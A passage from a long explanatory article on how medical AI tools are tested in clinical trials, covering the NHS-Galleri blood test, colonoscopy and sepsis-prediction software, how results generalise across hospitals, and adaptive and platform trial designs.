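GRAIL's chief scientific officer, Harpal Kumar, gives much the same explanation and expects more late-stage cancers to appear in the control arm with longer follow-up. In the example, that would close the gap of 6 cancers and bring the ratio down to 1.00. The ratio would fall below 1 only if some of the cancers the test found at stage I or II would otherwise have reached stage III or IV. This is possible, since the test arm had 16% more cancers diagnosed at stages I and II among the 12 types. The NHS-Galleri team plans to repeat the analysis with 12 more months of data.

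The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports the counts for all types of cancer, which give a sense of how many diagnoses the test brought forward.

| Cancers diagnosed | With Galleri | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through screening | 1,173 | 290 | +883 |
| In other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
| Total | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

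The second row is the total minus the first. If the two arms were otherwise alike, about three quarters of the 883 extra cancers found by screening would have been diagnosed during the trial anyway, because of symptoms or in an emergency. The other 237 would have been diagnosed later or never. To separate these possibilities, the researchers can test the stored blood from the control arm and see how many people who would have had a positive first result developed cancer without being told that result. If cancers in the tested arm still outnumber those in the control arm after several years, the excess is probably overdiagnosis.

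Poor accuracy does not explain the missed endpoint. GRAIL reports a specificity of 99.55%, and 937 of the 1,801 people with positive results (52%) turned out to have cancer, in line with its earlier studies. Follow-up tests found no cancer in the other 864. Sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year of a test was 54.7% for the 12 types and 30.7% for all types, so a negative result is weak reassurance.

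### Two ways to read the stage IV result

Charles Swanton, one of the trial's chief investigators, calls the fall in stage IV cancers "clinically meaningful". There is a fairly strong case for taking it seriously. Stage IV cancer is usually the hardest to cure, and the combined endpoint did not count a shift from stage IV to stage III as an improvement. According to GRAIL, five-year survival in England is 64.2% for stage III bowel cancer and 11.0% for stage IV. Emergency diagnoses also fell, by 20% across all cancer types, as one would expect if the test were catching dangerous disease earlier.

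A sceptic can point out that the researchers chose the combined endpoint themselves, and that once it failed, their own rules left none of the allowed 5% risk of error for other tests. This is why GRAIL calls the stage IV result "nominally" significant. The interval for the whole trial ends at 0.998, so the p-value is about 0.04. The register lists 17 secondary outcomes, several with more than one comparison, and a p-value of 0.04 from a long list is much weaker evidence than one from a single planned test.

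The register also leaves some doubt about when the researchers settled on these comparisons. Its current wording, with the fixed order of tests and stage IV as a named secondary outcome, dates from 13 April 2026. GRAIL had already announced in February that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, according to Newswav's *Galleri blood test feasible at scale on NHS say experts*. The older entry mentioned only the incidence and stage of cancers at diagnosis. Both GRAIL and Swanton describe the stage IV endpoint as pre-specified, and the protocol published in 2022 would be a better place to check this than the register. The trial also failed under the new wording.

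The two readings disagree mainly about what stage means for patients. If people whose cancer is found at stage III instead of stage IV gained the full difference in survival, about 7 more of 14 such patients with bowel cancer would be alive after five years. If their tumours had already spread invisibly, the 14 might die when they would have died anyway, having only learned of their cancer earlier. Survival figures by stage can't settle this because they come from patients whose cancers doctors found in other ways. The researchers will compare cancer deaths for up to eight years after randomisation. Until then, the stage IV result is a good reason to continue the trial but not to start a national programme.

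### More polyps in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy software has had far more trials than any other kind of machine-learning tool. In the review by Han and colleagues, all 37 gastroenterology trials tested software that helps a doctor by analysing live video, and 29 were favourable. One reason there are so many trials is that endoscopists remove the growths they find, so a second examination of the same bowel is not a fair test. Software that reads X-rays can be tested without randomising patients, because radiologists can read the same images with and without it.

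In most trials, software clearly raises the adenoma detection rate, the usual endpoint, though some of the gain may come from distracting shams or from control-arm doctors who had come to rely on the software. But Han and colleagues cite a 2023 pooled analysis of 21 trials in which software increased the detection of polyps but did not significantly increase the detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer.

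In an invented example, doctors examine 1,000 patients without software and find adenomas in 300, of whom 60 have an advanced one. With software, they find adenomas in 360 of 1,000 patients, and again 60 have an advanced one. The detection rate has risen from 30% to 36%, but the whole increase comes from small growths. The additional 60 patients have a polyp removed, and some will return for earlier check-ups, which carry small risks and take up appointments that others are waiting for.

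The software may still find more advanced adenomas, despite the lack of a significant increase. They are uncommon, so trials need many patients to detect a change. Raising the share of patients found to have one from 6% to 7% would be worthwhile, but a trial would need about 9,500 patients in each arm to detect that increase with 80% power. A trial with deaths from bowel cancer as its endpoint would need even more patients and would have to run for many years.

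Whether a guideline panel recommends the software therefore depends on how far it trusts the adenoma detection rate as a surrogate. Endoscopists who find more adenomas generally have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but they may also be more careful in other ways, such as cleaning and inspecting the whole bowel. If small adenomas rarely become cancer, software that finds only additional small ones would not bring the same benefit. Panels can reach opposite conclusions from the same trials because they weigh this uncertain benefit differently against the extra procedures.

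The software does not usually save time either. Han and colleagues found 32 gastroenterology trials that recorded examination time. Examinations took significantly longer with software in 12 of them and less time in two. But in radiology, all five trials that measured time found a saving, which is consistent with MASAI's results.

### Changing what clinicians and patients do

Other trials tested models that forecast risk or guide treatment. Two stepped-wedge trials included by Han and colleagues had different results. In the first, published in 2020, oncologists received a model's estimates of their patients' risk of dying, along with prompts designed to influence the oncologists' behaviour. They then had more conversations with patients about serious illness and the care the patients wanted. In the second, from 2019, a model identified people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,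 who had a high risk of stroke. The aim was to get more of them onto drugs that prevent blood clots, but new prescriptions did not increase.

Prompts may explain the difference. Doctors still have to find time to act on a forecast, and a well-timed reminder can help. But the cancer trial introduced the forecasts and the prompts together, so it can't show how much the model contributed. Prompting oncologists about every patient above a certain age might have worked nearly as well. The doctors in the stroke trial may also have already had good reasons for not prescribing, such as a patient's history of bleeding, in which case a list of high-risk patients would have given them little new information.

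Having more conversations about serious illness changes care but does not in itself show that patients benefit, though such conversations are easier to value for their own sake than finding more polyps. Some trials used endpoints that a patient would notice. One found that patients had less pain after surgery when the anaesthetist used a monitor that estimates the body's response to painful stimuli. Another, SHIELD-RT, used a model to direct extra check-ups to patients having radiotherapy and measured how often patients needed acute care.

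In a trial of eye screening for people with diabetes, patients who learned the software's result immediately were more likely to attend a specialist appointment than patients who had to wait for a clinician to grade their images. This benefit had little to do with the software being more accurate than a clinician, so a slightly less accurate model could be the better choice in such a clinic if its speed brought more people to treatment.

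Some trials only aimed to show that software could replace part of a clinician's work. For example, a chatbot that gave genetic counselling to women newly diagnosed with breast cancer was non-inferior to in-person counselling. As with MASAI, this result is appealing because the software could free staff time.

### Large language models

Very few studies of language models in medicine are randomised trials. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, of which 84 (0.7%) were randomised trials. Including other clinical trials and observational studies brings the total to 296 (2.5%), a share that has not risen over the last five quarters. The fastest-growing topic was agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, but only seven of its 678 papers were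 trials or observational studies.

The trials tend to test old models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Of the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 62% named a model family its developer had stopped updating. Half of the 58 did not specify the version or anything else that would identify the system.

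Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that this gap comes from which models researchers choose, not from how long trials take. Their evidence is that trials of families still under development lagged no further behind than other studies of those families. This conclusion is probably too strong. A trial that chose a current model in 2023 and appeared in 2026 could fall in the discontinued group because it took three years, so separating the groups hides some of the effect of duration. The current group also had only 22 trials. The map puts "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, but the product has run on several models, so some trials that gave no version may have tested a newer one.

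Few of these trials provide evidence about patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues' trial in 16 Kenyan clinics did count treatment failures, but found no clear difference between the arms.

It is very hard to choose the size of such a trial when the outcome is rare. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each arm if they randomised patients individually. If the outcomes of one clinician's patients had a correlation of 0.01, the 103 clinicians in the Kenyan trial could not provide more information than 10,300 independent patients, however many they treated. That is less than half the number needed. With a correlation of 0.001, which is plausible for a rare outcome, about 27,000 patients in total would be enough. A trial of advice on a more dangerous condition, where treatment fails more often, could be much smaller.

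### The main results compared

| Trial | Comparison | Endpoint | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, 105,934 women | Software triage and detection support against double reading | Interval cancers | 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000; ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Screening can use 44% less reading time without raising interval cancers by more than 20% |
| NHS-Galleri, about 142,000 people | Annual blood test plus usual screening against usual screening | Stage III and IV cancers of 12 types | Ratio 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | No reduction in late-stage cancer so far; fewer stage IV cancers is a finding to confirm |
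| Colonoscopy, 21 trials pooled | Examination with against without detection software | Polyps and advanced adenomas | More polyps; no significant rise in advanced adenomas | Doctors find more growths; the effect on bowel cancer is unknown |
| Risk of death in cancer patients | Model estimates and prompts against usual care | Conversations about serious illness | More conversations | The package changes what oncologists do, but the model's share is unknown |
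| Stroke risk in atrial fibrillation | Care before against after a model identified high-risk patients | New prescriptions of anti-clotting drugs | No increase | Identifying patients at risk did not change their treatment |
| Diabetic eye screening | Immediate software result against waiting for a clinician | Attendance at a specialist | Higher attendance | A fast result can bring more patients to a specialist |
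| Language model in Kenyan clinics | Clinicians with against without the model's advice | Treatment failure | 2.2% against 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77, not significant | Neither benefit nor harm |

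## Will a good result hold in other hospitals and for other patients?

MASAI tested its software on women in Sweden, and the Kenyan language-model trial took place in 16 clinics. A hospital elsewhere needs to know whether the model will be as accurate on its own patients and whether using the tool will help them as much. These are separate questions, though people often take an answer to the first as an answer to the second. A model can stay accurate in a new hospital but fail to help patients because nobody is free to act on its output. It can also lose some accuracy and still help more than it did in the trial, if the new hospital's usual care is worse.

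### Does the model stay accurate?

Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at that university and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 in which patients had sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

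Most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 did not, which is 7% of all sepsis cases. Fosset and colleagues misreport this 7% as the share of sepsis cases the model identified. They also attribute the poor result to a decline over time, but the Michigan study covered a single period of about ten months, so it could not have shown a decline.

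Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from different definitions of sepsis. One Michigan researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, including when the sepsis began.

The Epic sepsis model's results have varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In one network of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

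A model's AUC can vary between hospitals even if it scores similar patients the same way everywhere. Suppose a patient with sepsis scores higher than 95% of patients with minor problems, but only 75% of patients who are seriously ill with something else. If a tenth of the patients without sepsis are seriously ill, the AUC is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.93. If half are, it is 0.85.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model's parameters using its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four, but its performance still varied between them.

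| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. The model also depends on how quickly a hospital does its blood tests, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

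A model that predicts how patients will respond to treatment can be even harder to transfer. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues trained models on data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, to predict which people with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

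| How the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 |
| On patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Predictions carried from one trial to another were better than chance in only 3 of the 20 pairings. These trials were unusually alike, since the same company had funded them all and they all used the same symptom scale, so differences between ordinary hospitals may be larger. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been at different stages of illness, the trials may not have recorded the most useful information, or outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run.

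The failure isn't inevitable, however. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes models that were trained on one group of patients with psychosis and reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 to 0.66 on another. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In that study, models with 33 informative variables generalised after training on 384 patients, but adding many uninformative variables prevented this even with 1,414 patients. Chekroud and colleagues had used 217 variables, which gave their models many chance patterns to fit.

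### Does the benefit stay the same?

Eye-screening software that had problems in Thailand shows how a tool's benefit can vary even when its accuracy stays high. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. Google's model could give a result in under ten minutes, and its laboratory accuracy was above 90%.

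Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's software. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports what they found. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images because Google had designed it to refuse photographs below a set quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic. A nurse at one clinic said the internet was so slow that staff screened only ten patients in two hours. Where the software worked well, it helped a great deal, and one nurse used it to screen 1,000 patients on her own.

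The model itself later proved accurate in Thai clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and had about the same specificity. But the study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and it had no control arm, so it could not show whether the model reduced sight loss.

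Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reports that screening software refused between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand. Suppose two clinics at the ends of this range each see 100 patients with sight-threatening disease. Suppose also that the model finds 91.4% of the cases in the images it accepts, and that half of the patients whose images it refuses go on to see a specialist, who finds every case. The first clinic then detects 88 of its 100 cases and the second detects 75, although the model is equally accurate in both. Better lighting would help the second clinic more than a better model would.

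### Trial patients and ordinary patients

Cancer drug trials have a similar problem, because their patients tend to be fitter than those doctors treat afterwards. Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, note that about one in five cancer patients is not eligible for a phase 3 trial. They suspect that doctors also prefer to recruit the younger and healthier of the eligible patients.

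To test whether cancer trial results hold for other patients, researchers built TrialTranslator, which uses health records to imitate finished trials. The records covered 153,402 people with advanced lung, breast, prostate or bowel cancer from about 280 US clinics. For each cancer, the researchers trained a model to predict how long patients would live after diagnosis of advanced disease, using information such as age, weight loss and blood results. They then chose 11 landmark trials in which a treatment had worked, and found patients in the records who had received either the new treatment or the trial's control treatment. They used the model to divide each trial's matching patients into three equal groups by risk of death.

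Doctors had chosen these patients' treatments, not assigned them at random, so the researchers weighted the patients to make the two treatment groups alike. Each patient's weight was 1 divided by the estimated probability of getting the treatment they received. For example, a frail patient who had a 20% chance of getting the new drug, and got it, counts as five patients, representing themselves and four similar patients who did not get it.

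The table shows how many months the new treatment added to median survival in four of the trials.

| Trial | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Original trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-189, lung cancer | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| CLEOPATRA, breast cancer | 38.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 16.3 |
| FIRE-3, bowel cancer | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| CHAARTED, prostate cancer | −2.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

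Across the 11 trials, the gain was typically smaller than in the original trial by 2.3 months for low-risk patients, 4.2 months for medium-risk patients and 5.7 months for high-risk patients. High-risk patients gained more than three months in only 4 of the 11 trials. In the prostate trial, however, they gained nearly as much as the original participants.

We should expect some of this difference even if a drug works equally well for everybody. If it cuts the death rate by 30% in all patients, and each group's death rate is constant over time, a group with a median survival of 20 months without the drug gains 8.6 months, while a group with a median of 5 months gains 2.1. But in the re-run of KEYNOTE-189, the relative gain was also smaller in the high-risk group (9%) than in the low-risk group (21%).

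Formal entry rules explain little of the pattern. When Orcutt and colleagues applied the trials' strict criteria instead of only the main ones, the gain in median survival changed by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. So a drug trial that relaxes its entry rules may still recruit few high-risk patients unless doctors also start inviting them.

These estimates are uncertain. To check the method, the researchers re-ran the trials on patients who met the strict criteria. Only 5 of the 11 hazard ratios fell within the original trial's confidence interval, and the estimated effects were on average 35% weaker than in the trials, so some of the shortfall, even in low-risk patients, may come from the method. For example, the records had no fitness score at diagnosis for more than half of the patients, and some patients on the control treatment later switched to the new one. In simulations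 with an important characteristic missing from the records, the estimates were biased, and larger samples made the confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value. Comparisons between the risk groups are probably more reliable than comparisons with the original trials, because the same method produced the results for all three groups.

The hospitals in a trial of a machine-learning tool can be unrepresentative, as well as the patients. Hospitals that volunteer probably have better computers and more enthusiastic staff than those that don't.

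### Estimating the benefit at a new hospital

*How to critically appraise and direct the trajectory of AI development* (Fehrmann, van Kruchten and de Vries, 2024) notes that most finished trials of AI devices took place at a single centre. A trial at many hospitals is better, but only if the researchers report how much the effect varied between them. Suppose an alert prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients on average, and the true effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 1.5. A large trial at ten hospitals might report a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 3 deaths prevented. But the effects at most hospitals would range from about 1 extra death to 5 deaths prevented, and about one hospital in eleven would have more deaths with the alert than without it.

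To measure how much a tool's effect varies between hospitals, researchers need patients in both arms at each hospital. If they randomise whole hospitals, they can't separate the tool's effect at one hospital from the other ways that hospital differs. A stepped-wedge trial is a compromise, since it compares each hospital with its own earlier results.

When the target hospital was not in the trial, researchers can reweight the trial's results to match its patients. They divide the patients into groups, estimate the effect in each group, and average the effects using the target hospital's proportions:

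Effect at target = Σ (effect in group g in the trial) × (share of group g at the target)

Suppose an alert prevents 4 deaths per 100 among patients who arrive with sepsis and 1 per 100 among patients who develop it in hospital. In the trial, 80% of the patients arrived with sepsis, so the average effect was 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 deaths prevented per 100. At a cancer hospital where 30% arrive with it, the expected effect is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 deaths prevented per 100.

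Weighting individual patients gives the same answer. Each patient's weight is their group's share at the target divided by its share in the trial, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for those who arrived with sepsis and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the others. The estimate is less precise because it now depends heavily on a fifth of the patients. For a trial of 1,000 patients, the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390.

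The method assumes that the researchers have measured every effect modifier, meaning any characteristic that changes the size of the effect and is more common in one place than the other. Suppose the alert in the example works only when a specialist nurse is on duty to respond. If the trial hospitals had such a nurse day and night and the cancer hospital has one only half the time, the true effect there would be about 0.95 deaths prevented per 100, not 1.9. Reweighting can't correct this even if the researchers know about the nurse, because no patient in the trial was treated without one.

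A drug's effect often depends mainly on features of the patient, which medical records tend to include, while a machine-learning tool's effect also depends on many features of the hospital, such as its staffing, lighting or internet connection. Researchers could record these at every trial site, but with ten sites they would have only ten observations for estimating how much each one matters.

### Should each hospital test the model itself?

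Some researchers think a model that works everywhere is the wrong goal. Fosset and colleagues argue that testing a model at one site, or even several, does not predict how well it will work in very different settings, particularly small remote hospitals and those in poorer countries. They think a model should use details of each setting to be more accurate there, and want hospitals to evaluate models locally and continuously.

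The Epic results support part of this argument, since each hospital needed its own cut-off. Chekroud and colleagues also see testing on later patients from the same health system as a practical but limited way to deal with the problem of transfer. Repeating the test matters because patients and practices change, and a model that passes this year may fail in two years.

A large hospital can quickly test a model's accuracy on its own patients. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 cases of sepsis. The University of Michigan had 1,345 cases in four months, so it would have needed about five weeks. A hospital with 10 cases a month would need three years, and by then the model might have changed.

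Testing whether patients benefit is much harder. Fehrmann and colleagues, who are oncologists, want prospective trials at many centres that are as rigorous as drug trials and measure survival, quality of life or cost-effectiveness. About 10% of the sepsis patients at the four health systems in the Epic study died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that death rate from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 6,400 sepsis patients, even if it randomised them individually. Michigan could recruit that many in 19 months, but the small hospital would need more than 50 years.

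However, Fosset and colleagues recommend formal trials as well as local monitoring when hospitals need to know whether a tool changed patients' outcomes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a hospital can infer from a benefit found elsewhere once it has checked the model's accuracy on its own patients. That inference is fairly safe if the hospital's staff respond to the output much as the trial's staff did. The hospital can check this by measuring how often and how quickly they act on alerts. The inference is weaker if the hospital has retrained the model, because the trial tested a different version. Researchers could reduce this problem by having every trial site adjust the model by the same written procedure, so that the trial tests the procedure as well.

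Hospitals can also pool their local tests by following one protocol. Sixty hospitals with 10 cases a month each could recruit 6,400 patients in under a year. Each hospital would then combine its own result with the average across hospitals, giving its own result more weight the more precise it is. Suppose again that the average is 2 deaths prevented per 100 patients and the standard deviation between hospitals is 1.5. If a hospital with 53 patients in each arm had 10 fewer deaths per 100 with the alert, its own result would get about 7% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be about 2.5 deaths prevented per 100. At a hospital with 1,000 patients in each arm, the local result would get more than half the weight.

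## How can a trial keep up with a model that changes?

Sixty hospitals might recruit enough patients in under a year to test a sepsis alert, but planning, ethics approval, follow-up and publication can extend the project to several years. Developers may release new versions within months, so Fosset and colleagues warn that a model may be obsolete by the time a trial shows that it works. In randomised trials of language models, the median age of the model tested was 21 months.

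The difficulty depends on how the model changes. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) distinguishes among locked models, models that developers retrain and release in steps, and models that keep learning from each new case. A trial of a locked model stays relevant until medical practice changes. A model that never stops learning has no fixed version to test. Models released in steps fall in between, and the methods below were mostly built for them or can be adapted to them.

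Cancer researchers have long had a milder form of this problem, because new drugs appear while trials are running and survival takes years to measure. They developed adaptive trials, which can change as results come in, under rules the researchers set in advance.

### Looking at the results early

The simplest change is to stop the trial as soon as the answer is clear. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that investigators in 33 analysed results while the trial was still running, most often every four to six months. Most had no rule for when to stop.

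Testing the results repeatedly during a trial is risky because each test can find a significant difference by chance. If two treatments are equally good and researchers test once at the 5% level, they will wrongly find a difference in 5% of trials. If they test after each fifth of the patients and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly find one in 14%. This is lower than the 23% chance that at least one of five separate trials would find a difference, because each test includes the patients from earlier tests. The error rate rises to 19% with ten tests and 37% with a hundred.

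Pocock's solution is to use a stricter test at every look. With five looks, researchers stop only if the p-value is below 0.0158, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* compares this with the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires very strong evidence at the first look and little more than the usual amount at the last. Pocock illustrated the problem of repeated looks with a lymphoma trial that compared two drugs with the same two drugs plus a third. The table shows the trial's p-values and the O'Brien–Fleming limits.

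| Patients so far | Tumour shrank, two drugs | Tumour shrank, three drugs | p-value | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 11 | 0.20 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 51 | 11 of 27 | 13 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 76 | 18 of 40 | 17 of 36 | 0.84 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 102 | 18 of 54 | 24 of 48 | 0.07 | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 126 | 23 of 67 | 31 of 59 | 0.039 | 0.0158 | 0.041 |

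The final result fails Pocock's test and narrowly passes the other, so researchers have to choose the test before they see any data. Pocock called the third drug's advantage interesting but inconclusive.

Interim looks at a trial's results require few extra participants. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that one O'Brien–Fleming look raised the maximum number of participants by 0.4% to 3.8%. Interim looks would suit a trial of an alert whose effect on treatment shows within days. They would have been much less useful in MASAI, where researchers had to wait two years to count each woman's interval cancers. Pocock also advised keeping interim results from the doctors taking part, since a promising trend can change how they behave. That advice is even more important for software, because the software's effect depends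 on whether doctors trust it.

### Arms that enter and leave

A platform trial can also drop treatments and add new ones under the same protocol. STAMPEDE, a trial for men starting long-term hormone therapy for advanced prostate cancer, opened in 2005 with a control arm and five research arms. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes how the researchers compared each research arm with the control arm at three interim analyses. They used failure-free survival, an earlier outcome than death, assuming that any drug that prolongs life would first improve this outcome at least as much. A research arm normally kept recruiting only if its hazard ratio was below a cut-off, which fell from 1.00 to 0.92 and then 0.89.

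At the second analysis, the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib had a hazard ratio of 0.98. On 6 April 2011 the steering committee closed both arms that contained it, and by that afternoon the randomisation system had stopped assigning it. The protocol already allowed for closing arms, so the researchers needed no new approval. In November they opened an arm for a newer drug, abiraterone, and 83 of 104 hospitals had permission to recruit on the first day. The abiraterone comparison took about 18 months from first idea to first patient. Sydes and colleagues estimated that adding a later comparison, of radiotherapy, would cost about 60% as much as a separate trial.

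I-SPY 2, a phase 2 trial for women with high-risk breast cancer, also changed the odds of getting each drug. The women took the drugs before surgery, and success meant finding no invasive cancer in the breast and lymph node tissue that the surgeon removed. Researchers sorted the women into eight subtypes using markers in their tumours. Every month, an algorithm updated its estimate of how well each drug worked in each subtype and raised new patients' odds of getting the drugs that were doing well in their subtype. About a fifth of patients went to the control arm. According to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*, a drug "graduated" when it had at least an 85% predicted chance of beating the control treatment in a phase 3 trial of 300 patients.

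Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, reports that 9 of 23 therapies in I-SPY 2 graduated between 2010 and 2022, and that 4 of the 9 have since won marketing approval. Berry designed the trial and strongly advocates the approach. Graduation was not meant to be final proof that a therapy works. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* describes I-SPY 2 as a search for drugs likely to succeed in phase 3, not as a comparative trial.

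Response-adaptive randomisation, which changes patients' odds of getting a drug as results come in, can make the drug look better than it is. In the I-SPY 2 trial, 37% of the 115 women assigned to neratinib had no invasive cancer left, against 20% in the control arm. Berry estimates that the neratinib figure would have been 27% if the algorithm had spread the drug evenly across subtypes. The 10-point difference was probably not all a gain for patients. In the subtype where neratinib did best, 33% of the control patients also had no invasive cancer left, so some of the women the algorithm steered to neratinib would have done well without it. The researchers avoided this bias by comparing each drug with the control treatment in groups of similar patients.

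### Versions as arms

Fosset and colleagues propose running new versions of a model as new arms of a platform trial and retiring old versions. A sepsis trial might start with usual care and version 1, add version 2 a year later and then stop assigning version 1. It could also use interim rules like STAMPEDE's. If doctors ignore a version's alerts, that version can hardly help patients, so researchers can drop it long before there are enough deaths to judge its effect on survival.

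Sharing a control arm also reduces the number of patients needed. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 patients per arm, so testing three versions of a model in separate trials would take about 19,200 patients, while testing all three against one control arm would take about 12,800.

If version 1 works, later versions become harder to test, because usual care is no longer a fair control. STAMPEDE similarly had to add radiotherapy to its standard treatment for some men when other trials showed that it prolonged life. Version 1 becomes the control, and the difference between two versions is likely to be small. If version 2 lowered deaths from 8% to 7.5%, a trial would need about 45,000 patients per arm to show it. Even showing that version 2 causes no more than 1 extra death per 100 patients would take about 11,600 per arm if the versions were equally good.

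A trial can enlarge the control group for a new version of a model by including control patients who joined before that version was added. Statisticians call these patients non-concurrent controls. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* explains that they increase a trial's power but can cause bias and false positives if outcomes change over time. For example, if version 2 has no effect but enters the trial in July, while the hospital's general care for sepsis is improving, a comparison with earlier controls could make it look effective.

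| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, January to June | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Control, July to December | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Version 2, July to December | 500 | 50 | 10% |

Version 2 appears to prevent one death per 100 patients when compared with all 1,000 controls, whose death rate is 11%, but it prevents none when compared with the controls from the same months.

The STAMPEDE trial compares new arms only with controls recruited at the same time. In I-SPY 2, Berry also used earlier controls, adjusting for the trend in outcomes over time and giving those controls less weight. This produced a control group about ten times the size of a typical research arm. Such adjustments usually assume that the trend is the same in every arm. That assumption is risky for software, because doctors learn to use a tool over time and may change how they work without it. In the Polish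 colonoscopy study, endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell after their centres introduced software, so controls from before and after that date were not alike.

Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which experts redefined in 2016, and argue that a trial under way during such a change would face "catastrophic confounding". This seems too strong for a trial that recruits its arms at the same time and counts deaths, because the new definition would affect both arms. The change could still make the result hard to apply, since patients who enter after it may benefit more or less from a sepsis alert.

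### Reusing patients from the last trial

Researchers can run a new model on the stored scans of patients from a finished trial and see whom it would have flagged, but they can't go back and give those patients a new drug. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial design called BRIDGE that is based on this difference.

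Suppose a finished trial took women whom an old mammogram model had flagged as high-risk and randomly assigned them an additional MRI scan or ordinary screening. The developers now have a new model. BRIDGE's main estimand is the effect of the extra scan on women whom the new model flags:

Δ = E[Y(1) − Y(f₀(X)) | f₂(X) = 1]

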